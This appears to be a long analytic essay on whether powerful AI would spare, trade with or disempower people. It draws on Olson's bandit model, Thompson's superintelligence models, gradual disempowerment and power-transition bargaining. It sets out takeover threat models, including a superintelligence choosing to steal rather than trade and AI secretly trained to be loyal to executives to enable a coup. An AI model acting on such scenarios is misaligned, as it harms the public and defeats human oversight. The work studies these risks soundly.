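Suppose people need 20 per cent of resources. If the AI would lose 10 per cent of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 5 per cent, it would lose only 15 per cent without a deal, so it would refuse any deal that left them better off than before. The damage people could do corresponds to the effects of resentment in Hume's argument. When people can do little to help or harm the AI, the outcome depends on how much it cares about them, as the treatment of Hume's creatures depends on kindness.

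Mohseni considers the objection that laws could protect people instead. He replies that once people have no leverage, the laws must be enforced either by another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or by a constraint inside the system, which he counts as a form of alignment. He also agrees that an AI with no use for anything people have could leave them alone. But it might want land and energy, and it could outbid people for these without violence.

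The Oxford scholar Malcolm Bull gives mercy a larger role than Hume gave humanity. In an interview with The Irish Times, *Why humans need mercy more than justice to survive*, he argues that people can live without justice but not without mercy, because nobody can always defend themselves against every threat. Hobbes started from the same vulnerability and concluded that people need rules. Bull thinks this vulnerability shows how much people already depend on others not using their full power to harm them, and that the prospect of superintelligence makes this dependence easier to see. He probably counts too much as mercy, since fear of punishment or revenge also stops people from harming one another.

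Other writers ask what people would owe to AI systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system with Rawls's two moral powers would be a person with claims of justice, even if it felt nothing. On their view, its standing would not depend on its strength, so people could not ignore its claims just because they could switch it off. They don't think any current system qualifies.

They are less sure that such systems would need justice from us. A system that can copy itself, survive indefinitely and run on computing power may not be roughly equal to a human being or depend on the same scarce goods. They cite Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city. They conclude that artificial persons would still have valid claims, but that philosophers would have to work out new principles for a society that included them.

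Some proposals for AI rights rest on mutual advantage instead. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend such rights as a way to protect people and ask whether AI systems would have a long-term interest in trading with humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems legally own their weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) and the computing power they need. The systems would then have a reason to support the law, because it would protect them from one another as well as from humans. But AI systems that want protection from one another could respect one another's property and still take ours.

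Hume took the motives of the strong as given, but people can try to shape an AI's motives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that an AI system would acquire a sense of justice only if its developers deliberately built one in. A system that acted on such a sense would respect the claims of people who could neither help nor harm it, so rough equality of power would matter much less.

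## Why the strong sometimes spare the weak

Hume's creatures could expect nothing from the self-interest of the strong because they could not hit back. But people who can't hit back may still be worth more to the strong alive and working than robbed or dead. Several economists have explained restraint this way, and Thompson has extended their explanations to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare.

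### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China, taxing people heavily and keeping much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army against bandits and defeated a large roving band led by a man called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took their money year after year and the bandits soon moved on. The economist Mancur Olson set out to explain this preference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993).

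A roving bandit takes whatever he can find, since anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect such visits produce little. A bandit who seizes a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, so he gains by leaving people enough to make their work worthwhile. He also gains by preventing murder, because each death leaves him one less person to tax. Olson compared this "stationary bandit" to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

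A simple model shows how much such a ruler would take. Suppose people produce 1 − t when he taxes their output at rate t. He then collects t(1 − t).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler collects the most at a tax rate of 0.5, which leaves him and his subjects with 0.25 each. The subjects are far better off than under bandits who take everything, but they have only a quarter of what they would have without the tax.

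The ruler also has a reason to pay for some public works. At a tax rate of one half, he gets half of any increase in output, so he will spend a dollar on a road only if it raises output by more than two dollars, even though the country would gain from any increase above one dollar. Olson calls a ruler's stake in the output of the whole society an "encompassing interest".

This restraint depends on the ruler expecting to stay. If he expects to be gone in a year, he gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, so he behaves like a roving bandit again. Olson thought this gave subjects reason to sincerely wish their king a long life, and helped explain why so many countries let kings' sons inherit the throne, though the son was almost never the ablest candidate.

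*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) tested the theory in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas. It used yearly data on armed groups in 650 places from 1995 onwards. In 2000, a rush for coltan pushed the mineral's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram, because Sony's new games console used it. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, which makes it easy to tax. Armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and taxed their output.

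Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose sharply after 2006, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings. There they could take a regular share by selling work permits and collecting poll taxes.

The results for residents fit Olson's theory less well. Households did better, as measured by their possessions, weddings and migration, when the settled group was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, but not when it was an armed group from outside. If a ruler's interest in revenue were enough to make households better off, they should have done better under outsiders too. Some of the benefit may have come from the groups' ties to the population.

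The evidence on time horizons supports Olson more strongly. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, studies remote Congolese villages that bandits had taxed, administered and protected. After an international military operation made regular taxation permanently impossible, the same bandits began violently robbing the villages. Weakening a strong party without removing it can therefore leave its subjects worse off.

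Olson also assumed that rulers want revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power above all. Unlike a roving bandit, who will soon be elsewhere, a settled ruler may also have a reason to keep his subjects poor, because he fears that richer and freer subjects would overthrow him.

### Somewhere else to go

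Subjects can keep more if they are able to leave. Suppose the people in the model could move to a neighbouring territory and keep 0.49 after the costs of moving. Their ruler would have to cut his tax rate from 0.5 to 0.3 to hold on to them. They would gain 0.24 and he would lose only 0.04, because people produce more when he taxes them less.

Olson saw this kind of exit in the capital that flows from dictatorships to stable democracies, even when it earns only a modest return. Armed groups may also have to compete. According to Sánchez de la Sierra, one Congolese militia that taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages set its 10 per cent tax on business turnover to compete with the government's rate.

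Money is easier to move than people, and people are easier to move than farmland. Rulers can also stop people from leaving by guarding their borders or agreeing to return one another's runaways. Being able to leave therefore most protects people who own something portable and have several rulers to choose from.

It also matters whether the stronger party can move. Victims can avoid a robber who stays in one place, and he then loses their business. But if he travels and they don't, refusing to deal with him does not stop him from coming back.

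### Leaving little to steal

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) examines a case in which the stronger side travelled. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans took cloth, beads, gin and some guns from the Angolan coast to villages in the interior of west central Africa to trade for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The villages could get guns only from the caravans, which sold them few, and most villages had no defences. Traders who robbed a village could reach the coast before anyone caught them.

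The villagers could not easily flee or fight, but they could choose how much to produce. Because the next caravan might steal any ivory they stockpiled, they could produce little more than they needed and leave almost nothing to steal. Traders could still get ivory by paying for it in advance and collecting it later. Once they had paid, they had a reason not to attack, because they needed the villagers alive and able to work off the debt. Villagers also demanded tribute from travelling traders, which Leeson interprets as a risk premium for dealing with them.

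Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. They would have seen more of the surviving villages than of those that raiders had emptied. Some of the same reports describe caravans that robbed people as they crossed the country. At one settlement, caravan members got no pay but were free to loot the surrounding area for food and slaves.

Producing little protects people from the theft of what they make, but not from robbers who want their land or want to take them captive. A caravan could still sell the people of a village that stored no ivory.

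### Thompson's model of a superintelligence

Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson weakens the human side of the model in four steps.

At first, people can still punish the system, for instance by cutting off its electricity or computing power. It will trade if it expects punishment for stealing. But the threat is credible only if people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, so they may not punish small ones.

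Next, the system becomes too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Let S be what the system gets by taking everything now, T what it gets each period by taking a moderate amount, and s what it gets in each later period if people leave. If it gives next period's payoff a weight δ, it limits itself to the moderate amount when

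δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of 10 for S, 6 for T and 2 for s, δ must be at least 0.5. A system with a lower δ is less patient, so it takes the 10 and lets people leave.

Thompson then considers a system with no rivals. People can't flee, but they will produce less if the system takes everything. The condition for restraint is the same, except that s is now what the system can take from people who have little reason to work. A patient system therefore taxes people, as Olson's ruler does. It might even commit to a maximum tax rate if that persuaded people to produce much more.

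In the last step, the system has only one chance to take anything, like a caravan that will never return. People respond as Leeson's villagers did, by producing only enough to live on. The system can either pay them in advance for zinc or ignore them. If buying zinc is worth 5 to the system and ignoring people is worth 4 (these numbers are also invented), it pays when it values a later delivery at 80 per cent or more of an immediate one. Otherwise it ignores them, and they stay poor.

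The worst outcome therefore requires a system that people can neither punish nor escape, and that is also short-sighted. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But a ruler's patience also depends on how secure its hold on power is. A system that expects its developers to replace it in six months, or a rival to seize its computers, would be in much the same position as an autocrat who fears a coup.

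The last step is also more optimistic than Thompson's description of it. He writes that people do worse at each step, but in this one they get their highest payoff if the system agrees to trade. In the two middle steps, the system still gains more by stealing from people who have cut their output than by trading with them. The last step assumes that people can cut their output so far that stealing from them isn't worth the effort. Without that assumption, the system would have no need to pay them.

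Even when the model predicts restraint, people may live badly. Thompson points out that the same reasoning applies to enslavement. A patient slave-owner would provide food, medical care and education to the extent that doing so increased what he could extract.

He also considers a system that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage. It is hard to see what they would pay with if the system has no use for anything they own or make. He relies on the theory of comparative advantage to show that they would have something to offer.

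### Comparative advantage and its limits

The theory of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 chips or 100 loaves in a day, and a village can make one chip or ten loaves. The machine gives up one chip for every loaf it bakes, while the village gives up only a tenth of a chip. If they trade at half a chip per loaf, the village can bake ten loaves and trade them for five chips, when it could have made only one chip itself. The machine gets ten loaves for five chips, instead of giving up ten to bake them. Thompson similarly suggests that a superintelligence would leave zinc production to people and save its computing power for harder problems.

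The gain in this example is relative to having no contact, and the theory does not compare trade with conquest. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that one party might do even better by killing the other and taking its property. European colonists traded with Native Americans and also took their land.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage never applied to horses, because they did not own themselves and could not choose to be left alone. Both sides agree that people should not count on the theory to protect them from a system that can take what it wants.

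In the tax model, a ruler can lose his reason to keep people on the land even if they are as productive as before. Under his tax they produce 0.5, and he takes half, or 0.25. Suppose he acquires machines that could produce 0.4 from the same land with nobody on it. If he has no other land for the machines, he does better by removing the people, even though they produce more while taxed than the machines would, because he would keep all of the machines' output.

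The occupants could try to outbid the machines by offering a fixed rent. A fixed rent doesn't depend on how much people work, so they would go back to producing 1. They could pay 0.5 and keep 0.5, which would be better for both sides than removal or the old tax. This would require them to trust the ruler not to raise the rent later.

The rent the occupants can offer is also limited. If they can produce at most 1 unit from the land and need 0.2 to stay alive, they can pay at most 0.8. Once the machines can produce more than 0.8 from the land, no rent the occupants can afford will save them. Whether AI will reach that point depends on how far it can replace human labour.

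A ruler's patience may not protect people in this situation. Suppose that clearing the land has a one-time cost of 1 and brings the ruler an extra 0.15 every year after. If he values next year's payoff at 80 per cent of this year's, the gains are worth 0.15/(1 − 0.8) = 0.75 to him, and he leaves the people where they are. If he values it at 90 per cent, the gains are worth 1.5 and he clears the land. In the models of Olson and Thompson, patience protects people because it makes the ruler care about their future output, but here it makes him care about the future output of their replacements.

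*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of an AI system that values cat videos and could make 500 with the energy a person uses to make one. The system would gain far more by taking the person's energy supply than by buying videos. The post concludes that comparative advantage leads such a system to trade only with people who already have some other protection.

A strong party may ignore people who produce nothing useful, provided they don't occupy something it wants. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to be worth guarding.

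### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humanity often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this comparison is wrong about why humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, digging tunnels for cables or keeping out of kitchens. People can't get most of these services by force, which at best lets them kill the ants and take their crumbs.

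Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, the colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. The estimate is rough and relies partly on how long meat ants take to strip a small carcass.

She argues that trade with ants fails because people can't tell ants what they want or promise them anything. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. An AI system could talk to people, and people can make and keep agreements, so the main obstacle to trade with ants wouldn't apply to trade between AI and people.

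But Grace concedes that the comparison with ants also fails in a way that is worse for people. Ants can do things that people can't, but AI systems may eventually do everything better than people can. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI systems become very powerful, so people might have niche uses for a while.

Some readers replied that communication is not enough. Dogs understand commands and rewards, but people mostly own them and breed them for obedience, and a working dog gets food and affection however much money it earns. Others answered that better communication would lead to more bargaining, since many owners would gladly pay a dog to stop eating things that make it ill. Even if so, the owner would still decide what the dog could refuse.

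Another reply was that even if ants could talk and keep promises, people would hire them only if no machine, and no ant bred to accept less food, could do the job more cheaply. The cafeteria example is persuasive because it compares ants with a human cleaner. A cheap enough cleaning robot would put the ants out of work, and they could then offer people only an agreement to stay away.

A stronger party may gain from paying a weaker one to leave. If poisoning an ant colony would cost a householder $20, the ants might offer to leave the house for $1, and both sides would gain. But a householder who could talk to ants could also threaten to kill them unless they left. If they believed him, he would not have to buy poison or pay them to leave.

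## Whether AI ends the need for other people's cooperation

Olson's ruler spares his subjects because he wants to tax them. Rulers have also needed soldiers to fight for them, clerks to keep their records and police to arrest their opponents, and any of these people can refuse or do the job badly. Some writers think this dependence explains much of what ordinary people in rich countries now have, including schools and votes, and that AI could end it. Their argument runs as follows:

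1. Rulers and owners have needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. This need gave ordinary people leverage, because they could withhold their cooperation.
3. AI systems and robots will be able to fill these roles.
4. Rulers and owners will use them in place of people.
5. So ordinary people will lose their leverage.

The conclusion follows only if people have no other source of leverage. The second premise also covers two kinds of leverage. People can be useful to a ruler, like taxpayers, or dangerous to him, like rebels or soldiers who refuse to fire on rebels. AI might end one kind and leave the other.

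### Why elites extended the vote

In 1831, Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, asked Parliament to let more men vote. He opposed universal suffrage and said he wanted to make a revolution unnecessary: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson accept his explanation. Poor voters were likely to tax the rich, so Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the rich did not pay the poor to stay quiet instead.

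In their model, a rich elite governs, and the poor can revolt only in some years, for example after a lost war. In such a year the elite can offer them money, but the poor expect the payments to stop once the threat of revolt has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem by letting them set taxes in later years.

For example, suppose the average income is 1 and the poor, who are four-fifths of the population, have 0.5 each. A 40 per cent tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would raise each poor person's income to 0.7. A higher tax would drive people into work that the state can't tax. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the poor to share the rest, giving them 0.625 each. The poor give next year's income a weight δ of 0.9.

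The elite can offer to pay people without the vote only in years when they could revolt. If they can revolt in one year out of ten, the offer is worth about 0.54 a year to them. They would do better to revolt, so the elite gives them the vote, which brings them 0.7 a year. If they can revolt in seven years out of ten, the same offer is worth about 0.65 a year, which is enough to prevent a revolt and keep the elite in power.

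The model therefore implies that a well-organized population may be less likely to get the vote, because it can hold the elite to its promises even without voting. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany's elite, facing the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, created a welfare state but kept control until 1919. Adult men could vote after 1870, but parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled the rural vote. Britain and France, where socialist parties and unions were weaker, extended the vote.

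The timing of British reform fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the 1832 act, which raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no need. After a recession and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament passed an act that increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

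Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped extend the vote, especially to women. Grey's speech is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was addressing a Parliament full of landowners and had reason to present reform as a defence against revolution whatever his motives were.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people won the vote mainly because they threatened those in power. The sociologist Charles Tilly developed an older explanation that gives more weight to people's usefulness. In this account, states needed taxes, educated workers and willing soldiers, so they had to offer something in return. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) rely on this explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment* to argue that AI could cause humanity to lose its influence without any sudden takeover. They cite South Korea and Taiwan,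 where investment in education helped bring about democracy after two generations. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the same countries to support their own explanation. Both governments gave land to peasants around 1950 because they feared communism, and the threat faded enough for them to put off democracy for decades.

If people have had leverage over governments mainly because their work was useful, they would lose it as AI took their jobs. If they have had it mainly because governments feared revolt, they could lose their jobs and still keep their leverage until governments had machines that could put down a revolt.

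### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or mineral rents rather than from their citizens' work, and political scientists call them rentier states. Many such countries have slower growth and more poverty than those with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a similar effect. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits from building schools, since educated people earn more. That incentive is weaker for a government funded by oil, and would be weaker for one funded by taxes on AI companies.

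The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor when long-ruling autocrats took power there in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

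This comparison shows that rents do not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they believe their survival depends on it. Oman's sultan came to power during a Marxist insurgency, so he had good reason to buy support. This again suggests that the ability to threaten a ruler protects people whose work he does not need.

Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine. By their own figures, it gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil, while the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway is a rich democracy and most Congolese live in extreme poverty, so the share of revenue from resources can't explain the difference. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and Congo has suffered from long wars and authoritarian rule.

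Norway's example is some reassurance for established democracies, but it doesn't show that they would survive full automation. The Norwegian state still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army. Even the most oil-dependent dictator needs guards and officials. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse because AI could replace them too, and because oil runs out.

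### Who would hold power instead

Writers who accept the substitution argument disagree about who would gain. Drago and Laine expect the gains to go to governments, AI companies and the owners of things AI needs, such as land and power stations. They imagine a large company that bought its analysts laptops in the 2000s. The laptops made the analysts more productive but were useless without them. In 2030, the company can pay $10,000 a year for an AI system that does an analyst's work better than the analyst. The company stops hiring juniors, later dismisses those it has, and then replaces their managers. The people at the top keep control, at least for a while.

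Kulveit and colleagues think even the people at the top could lose control. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, so executives have an incentive to give up control. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked and none plots against anyone.

They observe that labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies grow coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it. If wages disappeared, companies would produce what those with money wanted, and the buyers might increasingly be companies run by AI. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in decisions. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford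 necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could also take power deliberately. Coups have always needed helpers, who may refuse or reveal the plot. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Hadshar makes the more general point that large projects have required many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Their leaders had to persuade these people that the work was at least acceptable, which a leader with an AI workforce would not need to do.

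Hadshar describes several ways this could lead to a coup. A government might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. A company might make its AI secretly loyal to its executives, and that loyalty could pass to later systems if the AI helps design them. Or an attacker might hack many military systems at once. The force would not have to be large, since a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

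A coup of this kind would require AI to replace or disable enough soldiers, so it could come long before AI replaced most workers and caused mass unemployment. It may also be easier to prevent than a slow loss of influence. Soldiers restrain a ruler because some will refuse an illegal order, and developers could train military AI to refuse such orders too. Outsiders would then need a way to check that the developers had done so.

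The economist Roger Myerson is more concerned with the middle class. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he contrasts AI with nineteenth-century inventions. Motors replaced muscles, but electric communication complemented human brains, because a telegram was useless until someone read it and decided what to do. Large organizations therefore needed many more literate people to process information, and the growth of this middle class may have helped democracy spread.

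Myerson divides today's workers by whether they could work from home during the Covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could, because they received information over the internet, applied their knowledge and sent new information back. "Caretakers" had to look after something in person. AI can in principle learn any job that consists of receiving and sending digital information, so networkers are more at risk. Myerson expects larger organizations with fewer people directing them, and more people in local caretaking jobs. Employers might also prefer using AI to training people, because a trained employee can demand higher pay. He suggests taxing AI to subsidize education.

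His account does not require AI to replace everyone. Caretakers would still have work, but they would have little say in where money and resources go. The historical link is plausible but hard to test, since literacy, incomes and democracy grew together in many countries, and each may have contributed to the others.

### Votes and property

People who lose their economic leverage could still vote for governments that tax AI companies and share the money. If AI made an economy ten times larger, a tenth of its output would be enough to give everyone today's average income.

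Drago and Laine reply that states compete, and one that pays its citizens a large income may fall behind one that spends the money on data centres. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens would come to depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on their taxes, so it could threaten to stop paying them. Redistribution would then solve the economic problem by making people rely entirely on elections working well.

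Elections have survived partly because they are hard to abolish. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that an elite can't take the vote back once it has given it, because people are hard to exclude after they have formed parties. This is not always true. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup a year later. Excluding people would become easier if governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests.

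Even secure voting rights do not guarantee redistribution. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not consistently reduce inequality, and that its effects on the economy can raise or lower inequality. But voters who had lost their wages would have a much stronger reason to demand redistribution than most voters in the past.

Property protects people in a similar way. A family with a house and shares in AI companies could live well without working, and its income would rise as the companies grew. People who own little would not have this protection. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their claims, and those in power could respect one another's property while seizing everyone else's.

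### Physical work and care

Robots have improved more slowly than software, and many people will want a human nurse or teacher even if a machine is cheaper. If so, AI might increase some workers' leverage. Suppose a hospital needs both office staff and nurses to stay open. If AI replaces the office staff, the nurses can still close the hospital by striking, and the hospital has more money to pay them.

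The gain might not last, because some former office staff would retrain as nurses and accept lower pay. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. If wages followed this path, the early rise would not mean that workers were safe.

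Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but think nobody with money will have a reason to fund schools. This would be true only if parents had already lost their incomes and could not vote for school funding, so it can't be used to show that people will lose their leverage. It shows only that wanting human services won't protect human jobs if the people who want those services can't pay for them.

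Officials may also be harder to replace than the argument assumes. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), argue against expecting artificial general intelligence to produce a bureaucracy without people. But a ruler might not need to replace every official. If AI let a tenth of them do all the work, he could keep the most loyal tenth.

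### Organization

Adam Smith saw that workers who bargain separately have little leverage even when employers need them. Acting together may also give leverage to people whom nobody needs. *AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) proposes the American agrarian movement as a model for communities that want a say over AI. The Grange was a nineteenth-century farmers' organization that campaigned against high railway charges.

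The railways needed the farmers' freight, so the Grange shows that organization can strengthen leverage people already have, but it is less clear that it can create leverage where there is none. Communities have things besides labour that AI companies want, such as land and planning permission for data centres. These give communities less leverage once the data centres are built, or if another town agrees to host them.

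People also need to talk freely and trust each other in order to organize. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make organizing harder, since a government could identify the organizers before a protest began. Hadshar notes that AI might also help people combine their preferences into decisions and see what their governments are doing. The outcome probably depends largely on whether ordinary people can use AI as good as the government's.

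### How far AI has replaced people

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that people were paid to do. Reviewers judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

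This is very fast progress, but the index covers only work that people can do remotely and hand over when finished. A client whose agent fails more than half the time also needs someone to check the results. Many jobs include tasks that nobody could write down as a project, such as noticing that a colleague has misunderstood a customer.

Employment has changed much less than the index. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports researchers' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

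Drago and Laine predicted that companies would begin by hiring fewer juniors, and several studies fit this. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The falls were concentrated where AI does the work itself instead of helping someone do it, which is Myerson's distinction between substitutes and complements. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster.

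Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. These results can all be true, because graduates who can't get work in an exposed occupation may take a job in another one. That would be a loss for them, but employers would still need their work.

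*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis which found that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The effects were clearest in a few fields, such as marketing, customer service and technology. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count excludes people they never hired.

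So far, most workers still have the leverage that comes from being needed, although young people trying to enter some professions have less. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants governments to protect that leverage by maintaining full employment, using gains from AI to pay for jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions. They could make such demands of private employers, but if the government paid for most jobs, workers would depend on its willingness to keep paying.

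None of these figures cover the soldiers and police whose refusal to obey would matter most in a coup. Tax revenue may be a better guide to whether governments still need their citizens' work. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of it that comes from companies. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A large rise driven by AI profits would make those countries more like oil states.

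## Why a fast change in power is harder to settle than a large gap

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of how voting rights expand, the poor turn down money because they expect the rich to stop paying once the danger of revolt has passed. Governments face the same problem when one country is growing stronger. That country would promise to behave well later in return for peace now, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong. This is called a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

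In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used this idea to explain preventive wars, in which a country attacks a rival before the rival gets stronger. Fearon thought the rival's growth wasn't enough to explain the attack, though other scholars had often treated it as enough. War harms both sides, and the rising country especially wants to avoid one while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions now and in the future to keep the peace. The deal fails because the rising country can't commit itself to the future concessions.

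In this account, a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown. In 1914, Russia's growing army alarmed German leaders. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans, and Germany's ally Austria-Hungary feared that this would destabilize its own empire. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He does not claim that fear of Russia's growth caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk being wrong.

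### The condition for war

In the one-round bargaining model described earlier, the holder of a territory can always concede enough to satisfy a challenger and still do better than by fighting. Powell considers a model with many rounds and a challenger that is getting stronger. In each round, the two parties divide a prize worth 1. The challenger would win a war with probability p in the first round and p + Δ in every later round. The winner of a war gets the whole prize in every round from then on, less a fraction c that the fighting destroys. Both parties value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now.

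If the declining party fights at once, it expects (1 − p)(1 − c) a round. Over endless rounds this is worth

(1 − p)(1 − c) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize in the first round. From the second round on, it must leave the rising party as much as that party could get by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − c). Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − c)] / (1 − δ).

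When the parties are very patient, δ is close to 1 and a single good round hardly matters. The declining party then compares what it would get per round in the long run, and it fights if

(1 − p)(1 − c) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − c),

which simplifies to

Δ(1 − c) > c.

The left side is what the declining party loses by letting its rival grow, and the right side is what the two parties together save by avoiding war. The starting probability p appears on neither side, so it makes no difference how unequal they are to begin with.

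The table applies the condition to a war that destroys a fifth of the prize (c = 0.2). The shares are per round, for very patient parties.

| Rival's chance of winning, now and later | Share from fighting now | Largest share from waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Deal |
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.44 | War |
| 0.95, then 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.24 | Deal |

When the rival's chance rises to 0.7, the parties fight even though a better outcome exists for both. If the declining party took 0.65 in every round and the rising party took 0.35, both would get more than the 0.56 and 0.24 they would get by fighting. But from the second round on, the rising party could get 0.56 by force, so it would not settle for 0.35. In the last row, one party is overwhelmingly stronger and always will be. The weaker party may get very little, but neither party has this reason to fight.

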